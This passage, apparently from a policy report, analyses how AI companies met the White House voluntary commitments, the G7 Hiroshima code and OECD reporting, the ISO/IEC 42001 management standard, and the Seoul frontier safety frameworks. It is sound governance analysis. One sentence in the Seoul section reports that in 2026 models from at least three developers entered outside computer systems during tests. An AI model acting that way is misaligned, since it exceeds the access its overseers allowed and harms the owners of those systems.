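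Each indicator came from the text of the pledge and had its own test. The commitment on model weights became three indicators: a secure environment for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff whose jobs require it. To pass the first, a company had to describe protections specific to the weights, not just general good practice in cloud security.

Anthropic and OpenAI each scored two out of three. Anthropic passed on the secure environment and on insider threats, because its published safety policy indicates that it has an insider risk programme. It failed on access because the policy discusses tools for managing access but doesn't specifically mention restricting access to weights. OpenAI passed on access by describing AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, but failed on insider threats. Salesforce sells insider-threat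 detection to its customers, but got no point for it because the researchers found no clear indication that it uses such a programme for its own AI.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13 per cent). The average differs between versions of the paper, with 52 per cent in one abstract and 53.3 per cent in the results section of the published version. Average scores for the eight commitments varied much more.

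| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Example of a scoring decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | No point for Salesforce's 19 internal exercises, which may not have covered the required risks |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% | No point for testifying to the Senate |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | No point for general cloud security |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | No point for Scale AI's prizes for hard exam questions |
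| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | Full marks for companies with no audio or image models |
| Publishing reports on new models | 7 | 64% | No point for Amazon's account of its red-teaming, which left out the results |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | No point for Adobe's fairness research, which the scorers did not count as safety research |
| AI for society's greatest problems | 3 | 35% | No point for Amazon's commercial services to drug developers |

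The two averages for weight security differ because of how Palantir was scored. In the paper's introduction, Wang and colleagues report an average of 17 per cent and list 11 companies with zero, including Palantir. In the detailed scores, they gave Palantir full marks by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. This raises the average to 22.9 per cent and leaves ten companies with zero. Weight security was the weakest result on either average, and no company assessed on it met all three indicators.

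The highest average, for watermarking, needs correcting in the same way. Most companies got full marks, many of them because they make no audio or images. Among those that do, the average was still 84 per cent, the best for any commitment. Apple was the exception, scoring zero despite having audio and image models.

Two of the four researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76 per cent. All four then discussed the rest. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so 76 per cent is reasonable but not strong agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the pledges and to companies' uneven documentation. OpenAI and Anthropic differ by one indicator, a gap too small to mean much. Disagreements over scoring cannot explain the much larger gap between OpenAI and Apple, though Apple had signed only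 five months before the cut-off.

#### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Adobe red-teams Firefly but scored zero for internal red-teaming because it was unclear which risks the exercises covered. A company may also guard its model weights well but say nothing about it, since a detailed description would help a thief.

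Wang and colleagues accept this but still think silence deserves a low score. At least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so some disclosure must be possible without revealing much. They also note that only the commitment on public reports obliges companies to publish anything.

That last point is slightly too generous to the companies, because in the first commitment they also promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in those reports. A score of zero for red-teaming is therefore closer to a broken promise than a zero for weight security is, at least for a model the pledge covers.

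A point does not prove that a company kept its promise either. All 16 companies got one for joining a forum on safety standards, because all had joined a consortium run by NIST's AI Safety Institute. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even where a company was doing something contrary elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers say that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. It's hard to see how else they could have scored a promise as vague as "protecting children".

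#### Who scored well

The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced AI. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the July signatories' business better.

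Some of the forum members' lead comes from the scoring method. Membership could earn a company two of the 30 points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. But those two points would account for less than 7 of the 33 percentage points in the lead.

How well the pledges fit a company's business probably explains more. Scale AI, for example, tests other developers' models before release and red-teamed GPT-4 for OpenAI, but it got no credit for that work because the pledge covers only a company's own models.

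#### What the researchers recommended

Among their three recommendations for governments that want pledges of this kind, the researchers proposed making each commitment precise, with a stated goal and a description of the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also proposed fitting commitments to particular companies or to their place in the supply chain, so that companies without model weights aren't asked to promise to protect them. They found some of this tailoring in a separate set of White House commitments from 2024, on sexual images made or shared without consent, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

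The third is to let the public verify the promises, for instance by having each company report, six months after signing, what it did to meet each one. Eight of the signatories had published or said something about their progress, but the researchers did not always accept these accounts. Meta counted its public documents on its models as information sharing, but the researchers were looking for something beyond what was already public. They preferred a page where Anthropic lists all its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Sceptics can use the page to start checking Anthropic's claims, though it doesn't show that the company has done enough.

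Of the three recommendations, governments have come closest to following the one on reports, although these were the G7 governments.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

When the White House announced the first pledges, it promised to work with allies on an international code. By September 2023 it had consulted 20 other governments about the commitments, according to the White House. The G7 countries had already begun talks on generative AI at their summit in Hiroshima that May, and they published the code on 30 October. It consists of 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI:

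1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release.
3. Report publicly on what systems can do, their limits and their suitable uses.
4. Share information and report incidents to industry, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks.
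6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Provide ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks, where technically feasible.
8. Give priority to research that reduces societal, safety and security risks.
9. Give priority to AI that addresses the world's greatest problems, such as climate, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
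11. Take suitable measures over the data that goes into systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Eight of these closely resemble the White House commitments. The main additions are the fifth, tenth and eleventh. The eleventh matters most to people outside the industry, because the White House commitments don't specifically address training data or copyright. The G7 also referred simply to advanced AI systems, without limiting coverage to models beyond the frontier.

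The G7 code's weakness was that no company had signed it. An outsider checking compliance in 2024 would have had no list of companies to start from, and each company could decide for itself whether the code applied to it.

### Reporting to the OECD

In March 2024, G7 ministers agreed to develop a way of monitoring the code and sought help from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that often compares its members' policies. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft reporting framework that summer. The OECD launched the final version on 7 February 2025.

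*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework as 39 questions in seven sections. The sections cover identifying risks; managing them and keeping information secure; transparency about systems; governance and incidents; marking AI content; safety research; and benefits to society. Organisations answer in their own words, at any length, and the OECD publishes the answers. Anyone who develops or deploys advanced AI may take part if they are based in an eligible country.

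The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025 and had published 25 by the end of the year. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first to report, as were several large Japanese companies and a preparatory school in South Korea. Of the 16 companies that signed the White House pledge, six reported in 2025: Salesforce and five of Wang and colleagues' six highest scorers. Apple, Nvidia, Palantir and Stability AI were among the ten that did not report. Voluntary reporting seems to attract companies that already publish a good deal, so it adds least to public knowledge of companies that disclose little.

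#### Two readings of the first reports

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in which Perset and Fialho Esposito examined the first 20 reports and described what organisations said they did in each area. Much of this is useful as a description of industry practice. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, a shorter account of the first 19 reports, found that all participants reported several layers of protection against risk, and that several used AI tools to test other AI systems. Companies that sell to the public often published documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses tended to share such information privately with clients. Only a few large technology companies had made much progress with watermarks and similar tools.

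In announcing the analysis, the OECD (2025) stated that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The reports show only that developers say they are taking such steps, and the OECD did not check these claims.

Bogen and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two Washington research organisations, were more critical in January 2026. They read the 24 reports then available, interviewed people involved and received 110 responses to a survey. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey is better for collecting complaints and ideas than for measuring opinion. About half of the respondents, who were interested enough in AI governance to answer a survey about it, had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail.

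The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers, and the rest fell somewhere in between. A customer comparing two suppliers might find that one described its ethics committee and the other described how it tested a single product.

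Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, had noticed the same variation in the OECD's analysis and attributed it partly to the loose structure of the questions. Bogen and colleagues agree, and show how the questions invited vague answers. Many were about whether an organisation does something, so a company asked about privacy could reply that it has privacy policies without explaining how it keeps personal details out of its training data. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave an error rate or a test score.

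The largest developers have the staff and evidence to give full answers, but Bogen and colleagues found that some of them relied heavily on links to documents they had already published and were vague about how their policies work in practice. Smaller organisations, which had fewer documents to link to, more often answered the question directly. Links also make it hard to track a company over time, because the company can change the linked page.

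Companies did benefit from reporting, because the questions gave them a reason to gather scattered policies, find gaps and settle who was responsible for what. Participants told the OECD much the same. These benefits are plausible, and they don't depend on anyone outside the company reading the report. But these accounts come from organisations that chose to take part, which are a poor sample for judging whether reporting is worth the effort. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the framework submitted a report.

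Bogen and colleagues recommended different questions for developers and deployers, a mix of fixed and open answers, some numbers, and a statement of which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked. But companies may not want their reports to be comparable. University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 participants met with objections when they suggested ranking or scoring the reports. Comparison helps companies with strong practices and hurts those with weak ones, and any company is free to stop reporting.

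Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which filed reports, and one of the review's authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. Even so, the review is not lenient toward large developers.

#### Version 2.0

The OECD (2026) launched a second version on 28 May 2026, which is simpler and more structured, mainly to help small and medium-sized companies. It separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents, and organisations can refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue instead of describing them again.

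These changes address the complaints about confusion and wasted effort, but they do less to build trust. The OECD's summary of the main changes lists neither independent checks nor test results, which would help a sceptical reader most.

More than 50 organisations pledged to report under the new version, and the OECD asked for reports by 1 September 2026 so it could include them in its next review. By late November its list had 35 reports dated 2026, including new ones from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ten reports, including one from the Paris metro operator RATP, came from France, which held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. No French organisation had reported in the first round. Mistral AI, France's best-known model developer, and SoftBank had both pledged to report, but the list had no report from Mistral AI and no new one from SoftBank.

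A wider range of participants suits the OECD's aim of spreading good practice, but it fits less well with the code's original purpose of guiding the developers of the most advanced systems. Even an excellent report from a transport operator may provide no information about the risks of a frontier model.

The OECD warns in its disclaimer that taking part in its reporting framework "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks", so a company cannot present its report as proof that it meets the EU's AI Act or the NIST framework. The OECD does not review or verify reports before it publishes them, and the organisations alone are responsible for their accuracy. It also offers participants recognition under a "HAIP Brand", which shows that they take part but neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they comply with the Hiroshima code itself.

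Results from the second round have begun to appear on the OECD's blog. The first post, *Inside AI risk management*, analyses reports under version 2.0. The second, *Governing agentic AI*, covers how organisations govern AI agents. Both present early findings and draw on reports that the OECD published without checking.

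## What the ISO/IEC 42001 management standard requires

Unlike NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, consists of requirements that an organisation either meets or fails to meet. Most concern how the organisation makes and records its decisions about AI, and very few concern what those decisions should be.

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which fill only 12 of the standard's 51 pages. The first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions, and most of the other pages are annexes that list controls and give advice on applying them. The text has not changed since 2023. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical national edition, and European standards bodies approved the original, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), without modification in March 2026. The standard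 is still not a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company that already follows one of those can reuse much of that work. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, which was introducing an AI assistant, began by matching the new requirements to its existing systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and the environment.

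### Clauses 4 to 10

Suppose a company with 80 employees sells software that ranks job applicants. It trained the software on past applications, and employers use the rankings to decide whom to interview.

The company starts with clause 4, on context. It works out which laws, contracts and business pressures affect its AI, and what roles it plays. It develops the ranking software but only uses the chatbot it bought for customer support. It then lists the people and organizations with an interest in its AI, such as employers, applicants and regulators, and decides which of their requirements the management system will address. Applicants may want an explanation of their ranking, but the company can leave that out unless the law entitles them to one. Finally, it writes down the scope of the management system, the main record from this clause. If the scope excludes the chatbot, the later clauses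 do not apply to it.

Clause 5 requires top management to issue a written AI policy, provide people and money, and give someone the authority to keep the management system in line with the standard and report back. The policy must commit the company to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement.

Most of the work specific to AI falls under clause 6, on planning. The company sets risk criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It designs processes for assessing risks, treating them, and assessing how its AI affects people and society. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains. The company also sets objectives, measurable if practicable, and decides who will pursue them and by when. This clause requires the most documentation: descriptions of the processes, the treatment plan, the result of the impact assessment,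 the objectives, and a list of controls called the statement of applicability.

Clause 7 covers support, meaning resources, skills, communication and paperwork. The company must decide what its data scientists need to know, make sure they know it, and keep proof, such as training records. It must also control its documents so that staff use the current version.

Clause 8, on operation, requires the company to carry out what it planned. The company must repeat its assessments at intervals it has chosen, keep the results of every one, and monitor whether its controls work. It must also control relevant products and services from suppliers. Clause 8.2 requires a new risk assessment when significant changes "are proposed or occur", but clause 8.4, on impact assessments, refers only to proposed changes. If the mix of applicants shifted without anyone planning it, the company would have to reassess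 its risks, but on a literal reading it could wait until the next scheduled date to reassess the effects on applicants.

Clause 9, on performance evaluation, requires the company to decide what to measure, when and how, and to keep the results. Internal auditors must check whether the company follows the standard and its own rules. Top management must review the whole system, including the audit results and any past failures, and record its decisions. The company chooses how often to hold these audits and reviews.

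Clause 10 covers improvement. When the company finds that it has failed to meet a requirement, it must correct the problem, look for the cause and for similar cases, and later check whether the fix worked. It must also record the failure, the response and the result, and an auditor should be suspicious if the record shows no failures in two years.

### Risk assessment and impact assessment

In a risk assessment, the organisation identifies anything that could help or hinder its own objectives for AI. It also carries out an AI system impact assessment, which covers how the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society.

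If the software ranks applicants over 50 slightly too low, the risk to the company is that a large employer notices and cancels its contract, or that a regulator investigates. If neither seems likely, the threat to the company's objectives is small. But a 54-year-old could miss interviews at every employer that uses the software and never find out why.

The risk and impact assessments overlap more than this example suggests. When the company analyses a risk, it must consider the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself, and take the results of the impact assessment into account. But it finally compares the risk with its own criteria, so it can document a harm to applicants thoroughly and still class it as acceptable.

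Clause 6.1.4 sets no threshold for when an impact assessment is required, although Dhiman describes it as a requirement for systems with a high potential impact. The guidance in Annex B allows an organisation to define when it will carry one out. The organisation does not have to publish the result. It may share the result with interested parties where appropriate, and it decides which parties those are.

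ISO and IEC give fuller advice in two companion documents. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), numbered ISO/IEC 23894, came out ten months before the management standard. It follows the clause order of ISO 31000, the general guide to risk management, and adds advice where AI needs it, though it adds nothing to some principles, such as fitting risk management to the organisation. It has more on systems that change as they learn and on involving outsiders, who can help define fairness or point out people whom the training data represents badly. It also includes a note on the word "risk", which often confuses people who work with both ISO 31000 and safety standards. In ISO 31000 a risk can be a good or a bad departure from an organisation's objectives, while many safety standards use the word only for possible harm.

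The second companion is ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). It appeared in May 2025, 17 months after the management standard, so the first companies to adopt that standard had to work without it. It covers when to assess a system, who should assess it, who approves the result, and how to set thresholds for sensitive or restricted uses. Its annexes include a classification of benefits and harms and an example template, which is probably the most helpful part for a small company. ISO sells it for 181 Swiss francs. An organisation can meet ISO/IEC 42001 without either companion, because both give guidance, not requirements.

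### Annex A and the statement of applicability

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls in nine groups. A control is a measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a required review before release.

| Group | Controls | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Writes an AI policy, checks how it fits with other policies, and reviews it |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Allocates roles and sets up a way to report concerns |
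| A.4 Resources | 5 | Documents the data, tools, computing power and people that a system depends on |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Sets up a process, keeps the results, and assesses effects on individuals and on society |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Sets aims for responsible development, then specifies, designs, tests, deploys, monitors and logs the system |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Manages data and documents how it acquires, checks, traces and prepares it |
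| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Informs users, lets outsiders report harm, plans how to communicate incidents, and works out its reporting duties |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Sets processes and aims for responsible use, and keeps to the system's intended uses |
| A.10 Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divides responsibilities, checks that suppliers fit its approach, and considers customers' needs |

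Twenty-five of the standard's 38 controls require the organisation to document something, which suits auditors because they can ask to see the document. Far fewer controls require a particular result. One is A.7.4, which requires the organisation to make sure its data meets the quality requirements it has written.

An organisation does not have to apply every control in Annex A. It first decides which controls its own risks call for, and may design its own or take some from other sources. It then checks its selection against Annex A in case it has missed a necessary control. It records its decisions in the statement of applicability, with reasons for including or excluding each control. It can justify excluding a control if the risk assessment shows no need for it and no outside rule requires it.

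An employer that buys the ranking software, for example, could fairly leave out A.7.2, on data for developing AI, because it doesn't develop AI. The software company would find it harder to leave out A.8.3, which gives outsiders a way to report harm. If the company argued that applicants deal with the employers and not with it, an auditor could reasonably reject that argument, because an unfair ranking hurts applicants most.

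Annex B contains 25 pages of advice on the controls. An organisation must consider this advice but may depart from it, and does not have to identify those departures in the statement of applicability. That weakens the standard more than the freedom to drop controls does, because much of the substance is in the advice. Control A.7.4, for instance, does not mention bias. The suggestion that an organisation consider how bias in its data affects the system's fairness appears only in Annex B.

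### How the company handles data quality

The software company's training data consists of 40,000 past applications. A data scientist notices that the CV-reading program often loses the employment dates of applicants who have taken a career break. The ranking software may then underestimate their experience. The company records in its impact assessment that people, especially parents and carers, could miss out on interviews as a result. Under its risk criteria, any known fault that lowers the ranking of a whole group is unacceptable, so the company has to treat the risk.

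It chooses control A.7.4 and enters it in the statement of applicability, giving this risk as the reason. The head of data becomes the control's owner and writes a requirement that no more than 2 per cent of applications in a training set may have missing or wrong employment dates. She applies the same limit separately to applications from people with career breaks.

Her team compares 1,000 applications with the original CVs and finds 18 errors, or 1.8 per cent, which is within the overall limit. But 12 of the errors are among the 100 applicants who had taken a career break, a rate of 12 per cent. With only a single limit on the whole set, the team would have missed the problem. The team repairs the program and finds six errors, or 1.2 per cent, in a new sample of 500 applicants with career breaks. The head of data signs off the set. The record consists of her written requirement, both test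 results, the version number of the data, the date and her signature.

The company holds its internal audit six months later. It has to be impartial, so the head of data cannot review her own team. In a company this small, the auditor might be a trained colleague from finance or could be someone hired from outside. The auditor picks four training sets and asks for the record of each. Three have complete records, but the fourth, which the company used for an urgent update, has none.

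The standard calls this a nonconformity, and clause 10 applies. The team runs the missing check and looks for other unchecked sets. It traces the cause to a release tool that let an engineer skip the step, and changes the tool to block any unchecked set. The auditor later returns to see whether the block works, and the company keeps a record of all this.

The auditor can show that the company follows its own rule. The audit did not cover whether 2 per cent was a sensible limit, or whether accurate dates are enough to make the rankings fair. The company could have looked for better requirements in the ISO/IEC 5259 series, which deals with data quality for machine learning, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not require it to.

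### Comparison with NIST's framework

A company that claims to meet ISO/IEC 42001 must satisfy every requirement in clauses 4 to 10 within its chosen scope. It can choose only which controls to apply, whereas a company that follows the NIST framework can choose among all parts of that framework.

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* includes one, provided by Microsoft, that compares NIST's framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. NIST reviews crosswalks before listing them, but warns that a listing does not imply that either document fully covers the other.

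| Subject | NIST framework | Matching part of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Map 1.5: determine and document risk tolerances | Clause 6.1.1: establish and maintain criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks |
| Fairness | Measure 2.11: evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results | A.5.4 and A.5.5: assess and document possible effects on individuals and society |
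| Failure of a supplier's system | Govern 6.2: have contingency processes for high-risk systems and data | A.10.2 and A.10.3: divide responsibilities, and check that suppliers fit the organisation's approach |

ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter overall on risk limits than the NIST framework. Unlike Map 1.5, Clause 6.1.1 does not expressly require the company to write down its risk criteria, though it could hardly document its risk assessment process without them. But the company must compare every risk it analyses with those criteria, and managers must formally accept the risks that remain. Neither document would prevent the lender in the NIST example from raising its error limit after seeing its test results. Under ISO/IEC 42001, however, repeated risk assessments must produce comparable results, so an auditor could ask why the same error rate was unacceptable in March and acceptable in April.

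NIST addresses fairness more directly. Its Measure 2.11 names fairness and bias, while Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 lists fairness among the effects that an assessment can include. A company could describe the possible effects on applicants in words, never compare its error rates between groups, and still plausibly argue that it meets A.5.4.

The match on suppliers is misleading. Neither of the two ISO controls mentions a contingency plan, so a company could satisfy both without a plan for an outage at its vendor. A company that relied on the table and its ISO records to claim alignment with NIST would have this gap. The mismatch illustrates Dhiman's warning that crosswalks tend to make frameworks look interchangeable when they differ in what they govern.

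ISO/IEC 42001 is much easier to audit than NIST's framework because most of its requirements oblige a specified kind of organisation to produce a process or record that an auditor can look for. In 2025 ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that do the auditing. NIST's subcategories cover the testing of the AI system itself more fully, with separate entries for validity, safety, security, privacy and bias. Dhiman suggests that companies set up the ISO management system first and use NIST's functions to handle risk within it, which seems sensible for a company that can afford both.

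### No fixed level of safety or fairness

The main objection to NIST's framework applies to ISO/IEC 42001 too, because the organisation sets its own risk criteria. The standard contains no maximum error rate or minimum level of fairness. A rival of the hiring-software company could also meet the standard while allowing wrong dates in 10 per cent of its records, provided it wrote that limit down and kept to it.

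*CEDAR-42001* (2026) raises a similar problem for AI that controls physical machines, such as robotaxis. The standard assigns no security levels to the parts of such a system. The paper proposes leaving the auditor's finding as it is and adding a separate judgement of how much assurance the evidence gives. This would tell a customer more, but somebody would still have to decide how much assurance is enough.

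*AI Cards* (2024) reports that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 did not meet the AI Act's risk management requirements. One complaint is that ISO/IEC 23894 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, without relating it to harm to individuals. ISO/IEC 42001 uses the same definition, but the criticism is less fair to its procedures, which require an organisation to consider individuals in both assessments. However, the organisation decides how much weight to give their interests, so the outcome can still be bad for them.

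ISO/IEC 42001 is intended for any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size or type. A note to clause 6.1.1 explains that industries define risk differently. A broad definition can suit all of them, but each organisation should first adopt a view of risk that fits its circumstances, and may borrow one from its own sector. Annex D recommends combining the standard with more specific ones, such as ISO 13485 for medical devices or ISO 22000 for food. The law may also set a minimum. EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an introduction from Estonia's standards body, stresses that the standard does not replace laws or regulations, and a company's AI policy must include a commitment to meet the requirements that apply to it.

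As with NIST's framework, this is a good reason not to set a single limit for everyone, but it does not explain why organisations may keep their criteria to themselves. ISO and IEC could have required every organisation to publish its risk criteria, or to defend them to the people its AI affects, without setting a limit for them. Instead, Annex B advises organisations to consult experts and users "where necessary". Job applicants are usually neither experts nor users, and the standard does not entitle them to see the limit the company chose.

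## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the safety frameworks that developers published

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 agreed to publish their limits on risk and to stop work on a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require companies to publish such limits, and the White House pledges did not go as far as the Seoul commitments. Twelve companies have since published a frontier safety framework, which sets out how a developer tests its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it, and several have loosened theirs. In 2026, models from at least three developers entered outside computer systems during tests.

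### What the companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names 16 signatories. Nine were American, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The rest came from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI), South Korea (Naver and Samsung), the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute) and China (Zhipu AI). 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia had also joined by February 2025.

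The Seoul commitments cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The White House commitments of July 2023 did not cover new models that only matched the most advanced ones.

Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk, without adequate safeguards, would be "deemed intolerable", explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It also promised to describe its safeguards and what it would do if a model reached a threshold. It would continue developing or deploying the model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to assign roles and resources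 for meeting these commitments, and to report publicly on how they carry them out, except where reporting would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

The signatories agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had each written one in 2023, so it was mainly the other signatories that still had to write theirs.

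The wording gives companies considerable discretion. They must explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk "if at all", so a company could comply by saying that they have no role. Governments help to define the thresholds only "as appropriate". A company's approach "may evolve", provided the company publishes its reasons. In the UK government's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

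### How a framework works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a useful example because the company acted on it in August 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the framework's main provisions alongside those of eleven other developers.

A framework begins with a dangerous capability, such as skill at hacking. OpenAI tracks a capability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. The company then sets a threshold, a level of the capability that calls for a response. One of its thresholds for hacking is "Critical". According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards.

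OpenAI's staff then run evaluations to see whether a model has reached a threshold and put the results in a Capabilities Report. A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers the planned protections. In most frameworks, such protections include security against theft of the model, and filters or monitoring to catch misuse. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that assesses the remaining risk and recommends what to do.

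OpenAI's leaders make the decision. They may accept the remaining risk and may decide without the group. A board committee can ask for information and review their decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside review is the weakest part. OpenAI requires outsiders to check its security controls, but they test other safeguards only if OpenAI thinks this is necessary and good testers are available. OpenAI does not commit to an audit of whether it follows the framework.

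Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, is organised differently, around Risk Reports that the company publishes with redactions. It covers how Anthropic selects external reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews contain. It also includes a roadmap for future safety work, recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer a central role in decisions.

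Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind was the only developer to include all four of their suggested risk areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI names a committee as the decision-maker and Anthropic names an officer, but Google DeepMind refers to an "appropriate governance function", so an outsider can't tell whom to hold responsible for a release.

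### Who published a framework, and what grades they got

Of the 20 signatories, 12 had published a framework by the time Stelling and colleagues finished their assessment. According to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Mistral AI, a French company, missed the deadline of the summit in France and still had no framework in mid-2026.

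Stelling and colleagues, then at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave equal weight to four areas (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process). They read only the frameworks, not system cards or research papers, and gave less credit when a framework said a developer "may" do something than when it said the developer "will". They published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores.

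The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) relies more on judgement. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, including survey replies from five of the companies. The reviewers weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute also campaigns on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff".

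| Developer | Overall score, Stelling and colleagues (2025) | Governance score, same source | Grade for safety framework, Future of Life Institute (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | Not graded |
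| xAI | 16% | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | Not graded |

The percentages make the frameworks look worse than they are, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard. They acknowledge that aviation has had decades to develop practices that AI companies are only starting to write down. Comparing the frameworks with each other is fairer. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its competitors would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18 per cent. Some of those provisions come from smaller companies. G42, for example, commits to a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework, and OpenAI does not. However, SaferAI helped G42 write that framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

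The scores measure what companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues could not check whether the companies follow their own rules, and they warn that a developer could score well even if it set its thresholds too high to catch anything. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

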